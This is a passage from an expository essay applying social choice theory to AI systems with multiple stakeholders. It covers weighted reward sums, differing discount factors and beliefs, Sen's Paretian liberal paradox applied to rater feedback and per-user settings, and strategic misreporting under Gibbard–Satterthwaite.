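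This rules out maximin in all but degenerate cases. Suppose there is one state with two actions. Action $a$ gives stakeholder 1 a reward of 1, action $b$ gives stakeholder 2 a reward of 1, and both stakeholders have a discount factor of 0.9. Always taking $a$ gives returns of (10, 0), always taking $b$ gives (0, 10), and choosing between the actions at random on every step gives (5, 5). Maximin ranks the random policy above the other two, but any single reward function gives it a return halfway between theirs. We can make the random policy optimal only by rewarding both actions equally, and then every policy is optimal. One exception is when the same stakeholder is worst off under every policy, because maximin then follows that stakeholder's reward.

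A lexicographic objective puts one return strictly ahead of another. For example, an operator might want a robot to be as safe as possible and consider its usefulness only to break ties. A weighted sum can't express this, however small the weight on usefulness, unless the two rewards rank policies in the same or exactly opposite ways, or one of them is the same for all policies. In all other cases, some change to the policy increases usefulness without affecting safety. We can adjust that change so that it also reduces safety slightly. If the reduction is small enough, the change still raises the weighted sum, but it is worse under the lexicographic objective.

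Skalse and Abate show that the same limit applies to maximising one return once a second return has reached a threshold, and to maximising the number of stakeholders who reach a threshold. An operator who wants to guarantee every laboratory a minimum level of service therefore usually can't express that aim as a reward.

How much this matters depends on what the reward is for. An operator who already knew the right deterministic policy could reward the system for following it. But Skalse and Abate point out that training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward must also rank imperfect policies correctly. They also discuss specialised algorithms that pursue such objectives without converting them into one reward.

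### Agents that can't share a coin toss

For a single system, weighted sums are more useful for finding good policies than for ranking them. A policy is efficient if no other available policy gives some stakeholder more without giving another less. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) shows that if the system can choose between policies at the start using a random number, every efficient policy maximises some weighted sum of the stakeholders' returns, with nonnegative weights. The random choice makes the set of achievable returns convex, meaning that it contains every point on the line segment between any two of its points. At each efficient point, a flat boundary therefore separates the achievable returns from better ones, and its slope gives the weights.

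The weights may not single out one policy, though. In the example with actions $a$ and $b$, equal weights give every policy a total of 10. If the group wants the even split of (5, 5), it has to specify that separately.

When several agents randomise independently, the set of returns they can achieve may not be convex. Suppose two delivery robots each choose loading bay A, B or C, and receive nothing unless they choose the same bay.

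| Both choose | Return to robot 1 | Return to robot 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 |
| C | 4 | 4 |

If the robots used a shared coin toss to choose between A and B, each would get 5 on average. If each robot tosses its own coin, they choose different bays half the time and average only 2.5 each. Without a shared signal, no other joint policy gives both robots at least 4, so choosing C is efficient. But C does not maximize any weighted sum of their rewards. If robot 1 has weight $w$ and robot 2 has weight $1-w$, then A scores $10w$ and B scores $10(1-w)$. At least one of these is 5 or more, while C scores 4.

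A designer who trains such a team on a weighted sum will never get C, whatever the weights. The designer can use an objective that isn't a weighted sum, or give the robots a shared random signal, which also makes something better than C possible.

### Stakeholders who differ in patience

So far, all stakeholders have had the same discount factor. Pitis gives an example of what goes wrong when they don't. Each day, an agent either works or plays. One objective gives a reward of 0.5 for play and has a discount factor of 0.5, while the other gives a reward of 0.3 for work and has a discount factor of 0.9. The agent adds the two returns.

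| Plan | Calculation | Total return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always play | 0.5 / (1 − 0.5) | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0.3 / (1 − 0.9) | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 0.5 + 0.9 × 3 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 0.75 + 0.81 × 3 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But tomorrow the agent faces the same four options with the same totals, so it plays again. If it replans every day, it plays forever, which is the worst plan in the table. The two objectives could also belong to two people who share a household robot.

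Pitis shows that this problem is general. The axioms are:

- Each stakeholder and the group maximise expected utility.
- They are dynamically consistent: if two plans begin with the same action, the preference between them today matches the preference between what remains of them tomorrow.
- The group satisfies Pareto indifference.
- The rule covers every combination of stakeholders' preferences, including those with different discount factors, and every stakeholder can affect the result.

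If there are three policies and none is a mixture of the other two, no group preference meets all of these axioms.

The proof calculates one difference in two ways. Take two plans that begin with the same action and then diverge. Let $\Delta_i$ be the difference between their returns to stakeholder $i$, measured from tomorrow. Seen from today, the difference for stakeholder $i$ is $\gamma_i \Delta_i$, so by Harsanyi's theorem the difference for the group is $\sum_i w_i \gamma_i \Delta_i$. But we can also start with the group's difference tomorrow, $\sum_i w_i \Delta_i$, and discount it by the group's own factor $\gamma_G$. With two stakeholders, this gives

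$$w_1\gamma_1\Delta_1 + w_2\gamma_2\Delta_2 = \gamma_G\,(w_1\Delta_1 + w_2\Delta_2)$$

If stakeholder 1 is indifferent between two plans and stakeholder 2 is not, then $\Delta_1 = 0$, so $\gamma_G = \gamma_2$. If only stakeholder 2 is indifferent, then $\gamma_G = \gamma_1$. Both equations can hold only if the two stakeholders have the same discount factor.

In the example, playing tomorrow instead of working gains 0.5 and loses 0.3 when judged tomorrow, so playing is better by 0.2. When judged today, the gain shrinks to 0.25 but the loss shrinks only to 0.27, so playing is worse by 0.02.

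### Why a compromise discount factor doesn't work

Economists had already found that using a discount factor somewhere between those of the group's members doesn't work. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, study people who must all receive the same stream of benefits. They define time consistency to require that the group's ranking of two streams doesn't change when the same first period is added to both, and doesn't depend on periods in which the streams are identical. They prove that if a group's utility function is smooth, time consistent and respects unanimous preferences, it must use one member's discount factor. If no two members share a discount factor, that member is a dictator.

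The following table, adapted from their examples, shows the problem. It lists changes to an existing stream of rewards and what each change is worth at three discount factors. (The values 0 and 1 are extremes that keep the arithmetic simple, and the proof works for any values in between.)

| Plan | Now | Next step | Step after | Worth at 0 | Worth at 0.5 | Worth at 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
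| $x$: no change | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $y$ | +1 | −6 | +6 | 1 | −0.5 | 1 |
| $z$ | +2 | −6 | +3 | 2 | −0.25 | −1 |

Suppose one member of the group has a discount factor of 0 and another has a discount factor of 1. Both prefer $y$ to $x$, the first because $y$ gives a higher immediate reward and the second because it gives a higher total. A group that used the average discount factor, 0.5, would reject $y$, because at that rate the loss in the middle outweighs the immediate gain and the discounted later gain.

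Voting doesn't help either. Suppose the group has three members, one for each discount factor in the table. Two of them prefer $y$ to $x$, two prefer $z$ to $y$, and two prefer $x$ to $z$, so majority voting produces a cycle. The member with the median discount factor doesn't decide the result, even though all three want the same rewards and their patience lies on a single scale.

Groups that add up returns with fixed weights show an inconsistency called present bias. Jackson and Yariv give the example of two people, neither of them present-biased individually, who have discount factors of 0.5 and 0.8 and choose between 10 units of utility each today and 15 each tomorrow. Today's option totals 20 and tomorrow's totals 15 × 0.5 + 15 × 0.8 = 19.5, so they take the 10. If both options move one day later, the totals are 13 and 13.35, so they prefer to wait.

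Jackson and Yariv also tested this in a laboratory by asking subjects to choose payments for other people. The payments were tokens in three colours, which stood for three dates. A recipient with an assigned discount factor of 0.9 received 1 cent for a blue token, 0.9 cents for a red one and 0.81 cents for a grey one. About three quarters of the subjects made present-biased choices and fewer than 2% were time consistent. Since nobody had to wait for the money, the subjects' own impatience can't easily explain the result. About a third of the subjects chose as if they were maximising the total.

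### Letting the weights change

Pitis's solution is to multiply each stakeholder's weight by that stakeholder's discount factor after each step. In the example, both weights start at 1, and after one day they are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Playing on the second day is then worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and working is worth 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so the agent starts work as planned.

If the discount factors are constant, we can write the result as a reward that depends on the time step $t$:

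$$R_t(s,a) = \sum_i w_i \left(\frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_G}\right)^t R_i(s,a)$$

Discounting this reward by $\gamma_G$ gives back the original weighted sum of returns. With $\gamma_G = 0.9$, the reward for play falls from 0.5 to about 0.28 and then 0.15, while the reward for work stays at 0.3. This reward is not Markovian, because the same action in the same state earns different amounts at different times. It becomes Markovian, and usable by a standard learning algorithm, if the state includes one extra number for each stakeholder that records how much that stakeholder's weight has changed. Pitis leaves open the choice of $\gamma_G$, which affects the size of the rewards but not which plan is best from a given starting point.

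Millner and Heal had published the same formula for the weights five years earlier, in a reply to Jackson and Yariv. In *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice* (2018), they argue that the earlier impossibility combines two separate demands. They define time consistency to mean that the group still prefers tomorrow the plan it prefers today. Time invariance means the group ranks future plans the same way whatever the date. Someone with a single discount factor satisfies both, but a group that adds up returns with different discount factors has to choose between them. With fixed weights it is time invariant but changes its plans, while with Pitis's weights it keeps its plans but ranks the same options differently on different days.

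After ten steps, the weight on play relative to work falls to about 0.003 of its initial value, which may look unfair to the impatient stakeholder. Millner and Heal show that the changing weights are equivalent to fixed weights if we measure each stakeholder's welfare over the whole period, including what they have already received. The impatient stakeholder gets less later because the group gave more weight to what they wanted early on.

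That defence works for a fixed group of people who all agreed to the plan. It is weaker if the system will also serve people who weren't there at the start, since the first group's preferences then bind everyone who comes later. Pitis discusses two compromises. The system could reset the weights every $N$ steps, or it could move them part of the way back to their starting values after each step. Pitis tries the second method on a version of the example in which the agent gradually comes to value occasional play. An agent that keeps to the original plan plays once and then works for ever, which is worth 3.200 by its first-day preferences. An agent that moves the weights back by 10% at each step plays once, works for 14 steps and then plays every tenth step, which is worth 3.105 by the same preferences. The second agent can therefore respond to the new preferences while doing only slightly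 worse by the original ones.

### Arrow's last theorem

Arrow was working on this problem in the last week of his life, when he described an impossibility theorem about environmental policy that he wanted to prove. Milgrom (2024) completed the statement and the proof in *Kenneth Arrow's Last Theorem*.

The theorem applies to a Markov decision process in which any state can follow any other, whatever the action, and no two stakeholders have the same discount factor. Policies depend only on the current state, not on the date. Milgrom calls a policy efficient if, from every starting state, no other such policy or mixture of them gives some stakeholder more and nobody less. Under these conditions, every efficient policy is some stakeholder's favourite in every state.

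The proof has four steps:

1. The achievable returns form a convex set, so an efficient policy maximises a weighted sum of returns, with weights $\lambda_i$ that are not negative.
2. Let $m$ be the most patient stakeholder with a positive weight. After one step, the policy must still be the best way to continue. The return of each stakeholder $i$ from then on counts with weight $\lambda_i\gamma_i$, or $\lambda_i\gamma_i/\gamma_m$ after rescaling.
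3. The policy doesn't depend on the date, so the policy that is best for the new weights is the same one as before. After $t$ steps, the weights are $\lambda_i(\gamma_i/\gamma_m)^t$.
4. As $t$ grows, every weight except $m$'s shrinks to zero. The policy must therefore be best for $m$ alone.

However, the theorem is false under Milgrom's definition of efficiency. The example in which action $a$ rewards stakeholder 1 and action $b$ rewards stakeholder 2 is a counterexample when stakeholder 1's discount factor is 0.5 and stakeholder 2's is 0.9. A policy that takes $a$ with probability $p$ gives them returns of $2p$ and $10(1-p)$. Raising $p$ helps stakeholder 1 and hurts stakeholder 2, so no such policy beats another, and mixing these policies gives no new returns. The fifty-fifty policy, with returns of 1 and 5, is therefore efficient. But stakeholder 1 would rather always take $a$, which returns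 2, and stakeholder 2 would rather always take $b$, which returns 10.

The proof fails at step 2. The fifty-fifty policy maximises the weighted sum when stakeholder 1 has a weight of 5/6 and stakeholder 2 has a weight of 1/6, but this shows only that no other policy based on the state alone does better. Such policies can't change what they do tomorrow without also changing what they do today, so the fifty-fifty policy might not be the best way to continue after the first step. If we adjust the weights as in step 2, always taking $b$ scores higher.

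To repair the theorem, we need to compare the policy with plans that change over time. The plan "take $a$ once, then $b$ forever" gives stakeholder 1 a return of 1 and stakeholder 2 a return of 0.9 × 10 = 9. Stakeholder 1 gets the same as under the fifty-fifty policy and stakeholder 2 gets 4 more, so the fifty-fifty policy is no longer efficient. Including such plans in the comparison makes step 2 valid, and the conclusion follows.

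Despite the word "dictator", the corrected theorem allows stakeholders with different discount factors to compromise very well, as long as the system can change its behaviour over time. Taking $a$ twice and then $b$ for ever gives returns of 1.5 and 8.1, which is at least three quarters of the maximum for each. But they can't have an efficient compromise that ignores the date. Milgrom notes that the assumption about transitions is meant to stop the state from recording the date, and that Arrow thought the date should be irrelevant to environmental policy. An engineer can remove this restriction by adding a clock to the state.

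This "dictator" is also weaker than the one in Arrow's original theorem, because the favoured stakeholder may differ between profiles. Jackson and Yariv's result has the same feature. If some stakeholders share a discount factor, then by Milgrom's argument the policy maximises a weighted sum over a group of equally patient stakeholders.

### Stakeholders with different beliefs

Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities. Pitis credits Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) with observing that it fails otherwise. Critch gives an example in which Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. The robot's camera will show the cake with a red or green tint. Alice thinks red has a probability of 90%, and Bob thinks green does. Each knows the other's estimate but keeps their own.

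If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. But suppose it gives the whole cake to Alice if it sees red and to Bob if it sees green. Alice and Bob each expect 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this bet to the split.

No fixed weights produce the bet. Let Alice's weight be $r$ and Bob's be $1-r$. Once the robot has seen the colour, giving Alice the cake scores $30r$, giving it to Bob scores $30(1-r)$, and splitting it scores 20. These scores don't depend on the colour, so the robot gives Alice the cake if $r$ is above 2/3, gives it to Bob if $r$ is below 1/3, and splits it if $r$ is in between. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3 two options tie, but Critch shows that using the colour to break the tie still leaves one owner worse off than the bet does.

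An efficient policy has to change the weights here as well. Critch proves that it must judge each stakeholder's interests by that stakeholder's own beliefs and multiply each weight by the probability that stakeholder assigned to what the system has observed. If the weights start out equal, their ratio is 0.9 to 0.1 after the robot sees red. Giving Alice the cake now scores 27 and splitting it scores 18 + 2 = 20, so Alice gets it. If the stakeholders share the same beliefs, the ratio of the weights doesn't change and we get Harsanyi's weighted sum again.

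The calculation is the same as in Bayesian updating, but here it changes how much each person's interests count instead of what the system believes. If Alice gave a probability of 0.6 to each of ten observations and Bob gave 0.5, Alice's weight relative to Bob's grows by a factor of $1.2^{10}$, or about 6, only because her forecasts were slightly better.

Bob agreed to this in advance, when he expected to gain from it. But it isn't clear that his agreement should count for much, since he and Alice accept the bet only because they disagree about the facts, and at least one of them is wrong. Whatever the true probability of red, the bet gives them an average total of 30, compared with 40 from splitting the cake. If red and green are equally likely, each gets 15 on average instead of 20. Pitis similarly objects that such bargains waste value when the system has better information than the people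 it serves, and suggests first trying to reconcile their beliefs.

An operator could also calculate every stakeholder's return using the system's own probabilities. Harsanyi's theorem then applies again, but the operator overrules a choice that both Alice and Bob prefer. Overruling them is easiest to justify when the system has evidence that they lack and can show it to them. Pitis asks whether an "objective" discount factor could resolve disagreements about time in the same way. That seems harder to defend, because observations can show that a forecast was poor but not that someone is too impatient.

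If stakeholders differ in both patience and beliefs, the two adjustments multiply. After $t$ steps, stakeholder $i$'s weight is

$$w_i \times \gamma_i^{\,t} \times P_i(\text{observations so far} \mid \text{actions so far})$$

where $P_i$ is the probability according to stakeholder $i$. The system can still learn from a single reward signal, as long as it keeps track of these weights and calculates each stakeholder's expected reward from that stakeholder's own beliefs.

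## Can each stakeholder keep a private sphere of decision?

A weighted sum of returns counts everything that affects the stakeholders' rewards, including how other people live. If one person wants pink walls at home and enough neighbours would prefer white, the sum can favour white. Someone who thinks the choice should be the resident's alone will want a rule that gives each person the final say over some private matters. Sen (1970) proved in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* that even a tiny amount of this freedom conflicts with the Pareto condition.

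### Prude, Lewd and the book

A stakeholder has the final say over a pair of alternatives if the group prefers whichever one that stakeholder prefers, regardless of what everyone else wants. A dictator has the final say over every pair. Sen's condition, minimal liberalism, requires only that at least two stakeholders each have the final say over at least one pair. Sen proved that if an aggregation rule has an unrestricted domain and satisfies both Pareto and minimal liberalism, its collective preference contains a cycle for some profile.

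Sen's example has two people, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel notorious for its sex scenes. Prude most wants nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd wants to read it, but wants even more for Prude to read it.

| | Best | Second | Worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prude | Nobody reads | Prude reads | Lewd reads |
| Lewd | Prude reads | Lewd reads | Nobody reads |

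Suppose each of them has the final say between reading the book himself and leaving it unread.

1. Lewd would rather read the book than leave it unread, so the group ranks "Lewd reads" above "nobody reads".
2. Prude would rather leave it unread than read it, so the group ranks "nobody reads" above "Prude reads".
3. Both prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads", so by Pareto the group ranks "Prude reads" above "Lewd reads".

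*The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (Geist 2009), a set of slides on Sen's paper, shows that the proof also works for other pairs. Suppose stakeholder 1 has the final say over $x$ and $y$, and stakeholder 2 over $z$ and $w$. From best to worst, stakeholder 1 ranks the alternatives $w, x, y, z$ and stakeholder 2 ranks them $y, z, w, x$. The group then ranks $x$ above $y$ because stakeholder 1 does, $y$ above $z$ by Pareto, $z$ above $w$ because stakeholder 2 does, and $w$ above $x$ by Pareto, which completes a cycle. If both stakeholders have the final say over the same pair, a contradiction arises whenever they disagree about it.

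The argument uses only one profile, so it doesn't need IIA, which links different profiles. It doesn't need transitivity either. Some rules meet Arrow's other conditions if the group's strict preference only has to avoid cycles, but no rule meets Sen's conditions even then.

An operator who chooses once from a fixed set of policies, instead of ranking them, escapes Arrow's theorem but not Sen's. Geist restates both conditions for choices, so that the operator must not choose $y$ if $x is available and either everyone prefers $x$ to $y$ or someone with the final say between the two does. Lewd's right then rules out leaving the book unread, Prude's right rules out giving it to Prude, and Pareto rules out giving it to Lewd, so the operator has no permissible choice.

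The theorem also holds for policies ranked by return, since stakeholders can rank any three policies that are not on one line in any order. A lottery over the three outcomes does not avoid the conflict if the rights also cover probabilities. Pareto rules out any chance that Lewd reads, because both would rather give that chance to Prude. Prude's right rules out any chance that Prude reads. The only remaining option is that nobody reads for certain, and Lewd's right rules that out.

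### Two raters and one output

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applies Sen's theorem to language models trained on several people's feedback. Two raters, A and B, compare three outputs about a political party. Output 1 calls the party fascist, output 2 denies that it is fascist, and output 3 describes its agenda as too complicated to fit either description. A ranks the outputs 3, 1, 2 and B ranks them 2, 3, 1. Mishra argues that respecting the raters' individual preferences puts 3 above 1 and 2 above 3, and that this conflicts with the Pareto principle.

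These rankings create no conflict. The raters agree only that 3 is better than 1, so the Pareto condition also requires 3 to rank above 1. B's own ranking, 2, 3, 1, satisfies every requirement. Mishra's text also assigns B the decision on both pairs, which would leave A without a protected choice.

The example works if A has the final say between 1 and 3, B has the final say between 2 and 3, and B ranks the outputs 1, 2, 3. B now wants a plain verdict, preferably "fascist", and A prefers that the model not take sides. The group ranks 3 above 1 because A does, 1 above 2 because both raters do, and 2 above 3 because B does.

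It's odd to call these choices private, though, because if the model gives everyone the same output, A's final say is also power over what B reads. *Single-crossing dominance* (2019) accepts Sen's condition for personal matters such as wallpaper, but makes a similar point about state surveillance, where the condition would give at least two people dictatorial power over some part of what the state does. Mishra's example of a classroom user who doesn't want to see language they consider racist is a better case, because a model can answer that user differently from the others.

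Even reading the book isn't a purely private matter. *A Model for the Capability Approach* (2025) points out that the two people's choices depend on each other, because at most one of them can read it. Pattanaik and Xu (2006), in *Conceptions of Individual Rights and Freedom in Welfare Economics*, describe this as an allocation problem, where a planner must assign a single object to one of several people.

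### Rights as control over one's own actions

Several critics concluded that Sen had misdescribed rights. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in 1974 that a right lets its holder settle some feature of the world, and the group then chooses among the remaining possibilities. In the same year, Gibbard described each outcome as a list of personal choices, one for each person. In *Individual Rights Revisited* (1991), Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura proposed modelling rights as a game form, which specifies the actions each person may take and the outcome of each combination of actions, without reference to anyone's preferences.

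In the main example, two people each own a white shirt and a blue one. Person 1 wants to wear the same color as person 2, who wants their colors to differ.

| | 2 wears white | 2 wears blue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 wears white | 1's best, 2's third | 1's third, 2's best |
| 1 wears blue | 1's worst, 2's second | 1's second, 2's worst |

Gibbard had shown that rights of Sen's kind can conflict with one another even without the Pareto condition, and these preferences illustrate how. Suppose each person has the final say over any two outcomes that differ only in their own shirt. If both wear white, person 2 prefers to switch to blue. Person 1 then prefers to switch to blue as well. Person 2 then prefers to switch back to white, and then so does person 1, which returns them both to white. So for each of the four outcomes, one person has a right that rules it out.

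Suppose the right is to choose one's own shirt, and neither person knows anything about the other's preferences. If each picks the shirt whose worst possible result is least bad, both wear white. Person 2 would have preferred to be the only one in blue, so the result violates Sen's condition if person 2 has the final say between those two outcomes. But both chose freely, and it's hard to claim that anyone violated their right to choose a shirt.

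If each person instead picks the shirt that could lead to the outcome they like most, person 1 wears white and person 2 wears blue. The outcome has changed even though everyone's preferences are the same as before. An aggregation rule can't represent this, because it must give the same outcome whenever the preferences are the same.

Pattanaik and Xu attribute the problem to contraction consistency, which links choices from larger and smaller sets. If person 1 owned only a white shirt and person 2 knew this, person 2 would freely choose whichever outcome they preferred. Sen's condition applies that result even when person 1 also has a choice, where it no longer matches what free choice produces.

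But control over actions doesn't capture everything we mean by a right. Pattanaik and Xu give the example of an employer who may dismiss a worker, but not because of the worker's religion. A list of permitted actions can't express this, since the motive determines whether the dismissal is permissible.

Someone must also decide which actions to permit. Sen replied in 1992 that the rationale for those permissions is what matters and makes the connection with his own approach clear. *On Initial Conferment of Individual Rights* (Suzumura and Yoshihara, 2008) describes a smoker and a non-smoker who share a train compartment. If the railway company lets the smoker decide, the smoker smokes and the non-smoker leaves, whereas both stay and nobody smokes if the non-smoker decides. Both arrangements give someone control over an action, so the company still has to judge which claim is stronger.

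### When free choices leave everyone worse off

Defining rights by actions doesn't remove the conflict with Pareto. Suzumura and Yoshihara credit Deb, Pattanaik and Razzolini (1997) with showing that versions of Sen's impossibility reappear for game forms. We can see why by giving Prude and Lewd a copy of the book each. Suppose Prude loses 1 if he reads and 2 if Lewd reads, while Lewd gains 1 if he reads and 2 if Prude reads. Each cell lists Prude's reward and then Lewd's:

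| | Lewd reads | Lewd doesn't read |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prude reads | −3, 3 | −1, 2 |
| Prude doesn't read | −2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Prude is better off by 1 if he doesn't read, and Lewd is better off by 1 if he does, whatever the other chooses. So Lewd reads and Prude doesn't, which gives Prude −2 and Lewd 1. Both would prefer that Prude read and Lewd not, which would give Prude −1 and Lewd 2. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which Prude cooperates by reading and Lewd cooperates by not reading.

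AI agents that each learn their own policy can end up in the same position. Suppose we give each agent in the earlier prisoner's dilemma the final say between any two outcomes that differ only in its own action. Since each agent always gains by defecting, these rights rule out every outcome except mutual defection. The Pareto principle rules out mutual defection too, because both agents prefer mutual cooperation.

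The agents themselves face no contradiction, however. They reach an outcome, although both prefer another. Sen's conclusion that no outcome is acceptable depends on the moral claims that each person is entitled to decide certain matters and that the group should follow unanimous preferences. An agent that controls a robot arm usually has no such entitlement. Its designer can change its reward or take over the arm without violating anyone's rights. The theorem also applies when only one party acts, such as a planner who assigns a single book. Conversely, two learning agents with the preferences in the shirt example wouldn't settle on a fixed pair of actions, since one of them would always gain by switching.

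Repetition can remove the conflict if the agents compare whole policies. Suppose they play the same prisoner's dilemma at every step with a discount factor of 0.9, and both follow the policy "cooperate until someone defects, then always defect". Each gets 3 at every step, for a return of 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30. An agent that defects at the first step gets 5 and then 1 at every later step, for a return of 5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14. Neither agent would gain by changing its own policy, and no other joint policy gives both more, so neither control over one's own policy nor Pareto rules this joint policy out. Prude and Lewd could reach a similar arrangement over a long series of books. But agents that learn separately may not learn to cooperate, because always defecting is the best reply to a partner that always defects.

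### Ways out and their costs

Sen suggested that liberty may depend less on the aggregation rule than on people's respect for one another's choices. People can still care about what others do. In the example of Prude and Lewd, it's enough for one of them to care more about his own reading than about the other's. If Prude lost 2 by reading and only 1 when Lewd read, he would no longer want to read in Lewd's place, and their free choices would satisfy Pareto.

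This amounts to restricting the domain, and an operator can't choose what stakeholders care about. Geist finds such a restriction hard to justify when such a small example already causes the conflict. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* finds the same conflict for the philosopher Philip Pettit's republican account of freedom, and argues that restricting the domain does not easily avoid it there either, since a freedom that lasts only as long as nobody minds what its holder does is not very secure.

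Gibbard proposed letting people waive their rights, which Karni describes as alienable rights in *Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics*. If Prude uses his right not to read the book, Lewd can use his own right to read it, which is the worst outcome for Prude. Prude therefore does better by waiving his right, and the group then ranks "Prude reads" first, "Lewd reads" second and "nobody reads" last. Lewd has no reason to waive his right, because it protects him from his own worst outcome, that nobody reads the book.

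The objection is that the rule infers the waiver from Prude's preferences without asking him. His right to refuse a book he dislikes is weak if he has to read it because Lewd otherwise would. Waiving also doesn't solve the problem when each person has a copy, because Lewd still gains by reading even if Prude reads, and Prude ends up with −3.

A binding trade would fix that. Prude could promise to read his copy on condition that Lewd leaves the other one alone, and both would sign. But each would then gain by breaking the agreement, so someone would have to check that Prude reads and Lewd doesn't. A private sphere is supposed to prevent this kind of supervision. In *On the Libertarian Assignment of Individual Rights*, Gotoh, Suzumura and Yoshihara (2003) also deny that Harel and Nitzan's proposal for trading rights deserves to be called a libertarian solution. The objection to supervision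 is weaker for AI agents whose actions are already recorded, since enforcing a trade between them need not intrude on anyone's private life.

Another approach is to discount preferences about other people's affairs. Gotoh and colleagues describe Sen's 1976 scheme, in which a "liberal" individual asks the group to disregard any of his or her preferences that conflict with what others want in their own protected spheres. Together, the two rights rank "Lewd reads" above "nobody reads" and "nobody reads" above "Prude reads". If Lewd is liberal, he withdraws his preference for "Prude reads" over "Lewd reads" because it conflicts with that ranking. The Pareto principle then no longer applies to the pair, and Lewd reads the book.

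Geist objects that a preference about someone else's reading may reflect more than nosiness. Prude might worry about how Lewd will behave after reading the book. The group can't tell without knowing the reasons for people's preferences, and an aggregation rule receives only the preferences. An operator who sees only reward functions has the same problem, since a reward of −2 for Lewd's reading looks the same whether it reflects disgust or fear.

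The group could also set aside the Pareto condition in private matters without looking at anyone's motives. Sen concluded that people who hold liberal values may have to give up the condition. The group then knowingly accepts an outcome when everyone prefers another, and critics can ask whom the right protects. One answer is that Prude has separate interests in what happens and in who decides it, and his ranking of the outcomes reflects only his interest in what happens.

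One could also narrow the rights instead of weakening Pareto. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) protects a person's preference only between options that leave everyone else's utility unchanged. For choices without uncertainty, this narrower right does not conflict with the Pareto condition. A weighted sum of returns with positive weights always respects it, because if only one stakeholder's return changes, the total moves in the same direction. But Lewd would then have no right to read the book, since his reading upsets Prude. In general, a person would lose a right whenever someone else minded how they used it.

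John Stuart Mill's principle of liberty avoids this by separating what people dislike from what harms them. *J. S. Mill's Liberal Principle and Unanimity* (2019) restates the principle as saying that a group may make a change its members prefer if the change doesn't reduce the welfare of anyone outside the group. Lewd may then read the book if Prude's distaste doesn't count as a loss of welfare. This seems closer to what most people mean by a private matter, but it requires a judgement about harm that we can't make from returns alone.

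### Separate settings for each user

Mishra concludes that developers should build a family of models, each aligned with a particular group of users, because one model can't respect everyone's private preferences. Separate settings for each user would serve the same purpose. The outcome is then a list with one output for each user, instead of a single output for everyone. If A and B in the corrected example care only about the answers they see themselves, A gets output 3 and B gets output 1. Both get their favourite, so their rights don't conflict with the Pareto principle.

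The conflict can return if users also care what others receive. Suppose each user can set their own assistant to give neutral or blunt answers. A wants neutral answers, but cares twice as much that B gets neutral ones. B wants blunt answers, but cares twice as much that A gets blunt ones. These are Prude's and Lewd's preferences, with blunt answers in place of reading the book. If both choose their own settings, A's assistant is neutral and B's is blunt, although both would prefer A's to be blunt and B's to be neutral.

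Separate settings therefore protect each user's choices by giving up Pareto when the two conflict. This seems reasonable for a matter such as tone, because A's wish that B receive milder answers gives B little reason to accept them. It is harder to defend when an output affects people outside the conversation. If one user asks for help writing abusive messages to another, the recipient's objection is not a preference about someone else's private affairs.

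A provider can fix some limits for everyone and let users decide the rest. In 1976 the economist M. J. Farrell proposed a similar division, which he called a "Liberal Partition". As Gotoh and colleagues explain it, the group treats outcomes that differ only in private matters as equivalent. It chooses one set of equivalent outcomes, and individuals make the remaining private choices themselves. Farrell admitted that where to draw the lines would be a major political issue.

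Suzumura and Yoshihara treat the choice of a system of rights as a separate decision, in which people rank each system together with the outcomes it leads to. They give conditions under which a democratic rule can choose a system that is both liberal and efficient. Those conditions matter because users can also disagree about which settings should be private. If there are three or more ways to divide private settings from shared ones, and users can rank them in any order, Arrow's theorem applies to that choice too.

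## Can stakeholders gain by misreporting their preferences?

An operator usually learns what stakeholders want by asking them, and they may not answer honestly. In the earlier Borda example, three stakeholders rank the policies $A, B, C$ and two rank them $B, C, A$, so $B$ beats $A$ by 7 points to 6. If one supporter of $A$ reports $A, C, B$ instead, $A$ and $B$ tie at 6. If two do this, $A$ wins by 6 to 5. The manipulation works because the Borda count violates IIA.

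If all three supporters of $A$ put $B$ last, $B$ can no longer win, but the other two stakeholders still prefer $C$ to $A$. They can respond by reporting $C, B, A$. $C$ then wins with 7 points, against 6 for $A$ and 2 for $B$, even though all five stakeholders prefer $B$ to $C$.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

A rule is strategyproof if no stakeholder can get a result they prefer by misreporting, whatever the others report. Majority voting between two alternatives is strategyproof, because a false vote can only help the alternative the voter likes less. Gibbard in 1973 and the economist Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved a limit on rules that accept every possible ranking and pick a single winner without using chance. If such a rule is strategyproof and at least three alternatives can win, depending on the reports, then one stakeholder is a dictator, whose favourite among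 those alternatives always wins.

Arrow's theorem does not apply to an operator who needs only one winner, but the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does if the operator also wants honest reports. The two theorems are closely connected because, if we ignore ties and alternatives that can never win, a strategyproof rule behaves like one that satisfies IIA.

Suppose no stakeholder can gain by misreporting, and the rule picks $x$. If one stakeholder then changes their ranking without moving anything from below $x$ to above it, $x$ still wins. Suppose $y$ won instead. The stakeholder must have ranked $x$ above $y$ originally, since otherwise they could have gained by reporting the new ranking. The new ranking then also has $x$ above $y$, so a stakeholder who really held it could gain by reporting the old one to get $x$, which contradicts the assumption.

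We can build a group ranking from the rule. To compare $x$ and $y$, we move both to the top of every stakeholder's ranking, keep each stakeholder's order between them, and see which one the rule chooses.

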